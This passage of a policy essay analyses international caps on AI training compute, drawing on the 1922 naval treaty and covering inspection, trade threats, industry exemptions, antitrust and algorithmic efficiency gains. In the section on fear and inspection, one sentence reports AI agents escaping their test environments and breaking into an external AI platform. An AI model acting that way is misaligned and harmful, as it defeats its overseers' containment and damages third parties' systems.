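Finke also sees a danger in a fixed term. Companies that expected no renewal would use the last years of the cap to prepare for its end, and opponents would know when to lobby. The Japanese services did both as they planned for the "treatyless era". Even supporters of slowing down may encourage companies to expect a cap to end. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to help develop ways to pace AI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, as saying that the slowdown he and others have in mind is temporary.

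The buildup after a compute cap ends could be faster than the one after a naval cap. In January 1937 Britain could only begin building its new battleships, but owners of chips already serving customers could switch them to training without building anything. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power would pile up under an international agreement like "dry tinder" and could fuel a very rapid advance when the agreement collapsed. It has therefore suggested that each side should be able to destroy the other's computing power. Finke's four months seems to be the wrong measure, since a country leaving the cap might not need to build a data centre. Four months would still give the other members time to switch their own chips to training.

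### Fear and inspection

In the earlier example, where building AI costs 3 a year and earns 5, a cap holds only if the parties estimate the danger at 4 or more. If their estimate is lower, the cap fails unless something else makes up the difference.

Shared fear has sustained arms control before. Finke notes that President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more, and that states later accepted international inspections on an unprecedented scale under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Accidents may similarly keep fear of AI alive, and they also cost the labs money. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and how failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. If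 such setbacks are common, racing earns less than the accounts suggest, and a steady pace might even be faster.

Both countries still have to be afraid for a cap to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that both gain if both hold back, but that a race between them also sustains itself. The same is true in the repeated game, because a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks between the two governments require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

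Inspection lets a cap last even when the parties fear a race less. If they discover a breach and respond within a month instead of a year, the gain from cheating, as a yearly income, falls from 2 to about 0.2. The danger needed to keep the cap in force then falls from 4 to 2.2. Faster inspection cannot lower it below 2, because even a cheat caught instantly still earns 2 a year from the race that follows.

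Auditors would find AI research harder to measure than battleships. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposed limit depends on audited reports of all of a company's computing power, since the company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company could also relabel forbidden work as permitted work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore count doubtful cases as capability research.

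On their plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra safeguards could hold the auditors' error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than it promised. Rivals may tolerate that during a one-year delay, but they might not accept it for decades.

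### Trade threats and payments

Salib and Goldstein propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade with China unless it joins a mutual slowdown. In the game, a penalty of p a year for cheating adds to the burden of an open race, so the cap holds when k + d + p at least equals the prize for cheating. With monthly detection and a penalty of 1, the danger needed to sustain the cap in the example falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A ban on chip sales would also reduce b, because a country that cannot get chips gains less from leaving the cap.

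The threat has to be believable for as long as the cap lasts, and recent experience is discouraging. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the United States and China raised trade barriers in 2025 and then negotiated them away. By the end of that year the Trump administration was refraining from new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described the United States as still undecided whether to bargain over chip controls or enforce them. If Washington trades its controls for other concessions, it can't also keep them available to punish a breach of the cap.

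The Montreal Protocol's import bans were more credible because the treaty required every member to impose them. China could also threaten trade restrictions, which would help hold the United States to a cap. But Salib and Goldstein's threat is one-sided, and a government that signed under pressure would have good reason to leave when the pressure eased.

Payments and exemptions could win over the companies. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers is an exemption that leaves the labs with the part of their business that earns money now. MIRI's draft offers joining states access to AI infrastructure. Governments could also buy computing power from the labs for safety research, which would make up for some of their lost sales. But if governments paid companies to hold back, a finance minister who wanted to economise would have a reason to end the cap, rather than to support it as in 1922.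 An exemption would cost the treasury less and would give some companies an interest in keeping the cap, as the makers of CFC substitutes had in keeping limits on CFCs. The labs' interest might not last, because a lab that sells existing models benefits from a cap only until its customers find better ones elsewhere.

### A wider range of terms

Negotiators may have to combine several of these supports. In her doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) studied 43 arms control negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010 and found that agreements last longer when they cover a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as inspections. Narrow agreements are quicker to reach but tend not to last. She attributes the short life of the first SALT agreement to its limited scope and short-term benefits. Her example of a durable agreement is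 the treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, whose intrusive inspections helped it survive the end of the Cold War.

Her evidence does not show that extra provisions make agreements last, because governments on good terms can agree on more in the first place. Russia also left the European treaty in 2023, ten years after she wrote, and New START expired despite its inspections. The finding still suggests a problem for AI, because a treaty with inspections, trade rules, exemptions and a procedure for changing the limits would take years to negotiate, and the technology would change in the meantime. Larsen and Dean's plan to start with a simple cap and meanwhile negotiate a fuller one is a reasonable answer, provided the first cap does not lapse before the second is ready.

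### The naval treaty as a trap

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws a harsher lesson from 1922. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, supports talks but opposes any binding limit. It argues that the Washington treaty favoured the party willing to defect. When Japan left in 1934 and began building without limits, the other members had spent years designing their navies around restrictions that Japan no longer accepted. Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme while others complied.

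The naval example is weaker than R Street suggests. Japan's notice ended the caps for everyone, so the United States and Britain had two years' warning and were free to build when Japan was. The long pause before that hurt them, because yards had closed and Britain had lost much of its capacity to make armour. The same could happen under a compute cap if chip factories closed for lack of orders. This would be less of a problem under a cap on the share of compute used for research, since the labs would keep buying chips to serve customers.

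The biological example is the more serious warning, because the Soviet programme was easy to hide and the convention had no inspections. R Street thinks AI has the same weakness and no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is true of a model's abilities, which nobody can infer from its size, but less true of the chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count chips much as naval attachés counted hulls, although they would also have to find out what the chips were doing.

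### Agreements among the companies

Labs that agreed on a limit by themselves could break competition law. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Critics could say that a joint slowdown protects the leading labs from newcomers and keeps prices high, as a cartel would.

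The government can remove most of the antitrust risk by imposing the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with their rivals. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that a lab start alone, by publishing who makes its decisions and stating the line it will not cross. That avoids an agreement, but it leaves the lab's competitors free to continue.

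### Gains that need no extra chips

A more basic objection to a cap on computing power is that better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips. A lab that cannot buy a larger training run can spend the money on making training more efficient, as the superpowers spent theirs on missile accuracy after 1972.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in under four years, and a present-day run of about 5 × 10²⁶ by the end of Finke's five-year term. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a factor of about six each year, at which a run at MIRI's limit would match the 10²⁶ run in about two and a half years.

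A cap should also slow progress in algorithms, because labs need chips to test new ones. How much depends on what the cap covers. Larsen and Dean's limit applies to experiments as well as the final training run, so it also restricts the research that labs would otherwise shift money into. MIRI's draft is meant to stop that research by law. Finke's example caps only the computing power used for training, and he acknowledges that AI would keep improving under it. He expects the parties to raise the cap in steps as AI becomes safer. But if algorithms kept improving by 3.5 times a year, the parties would have to cut the cap by about 70 per cent every year just to hold capabilities constant.
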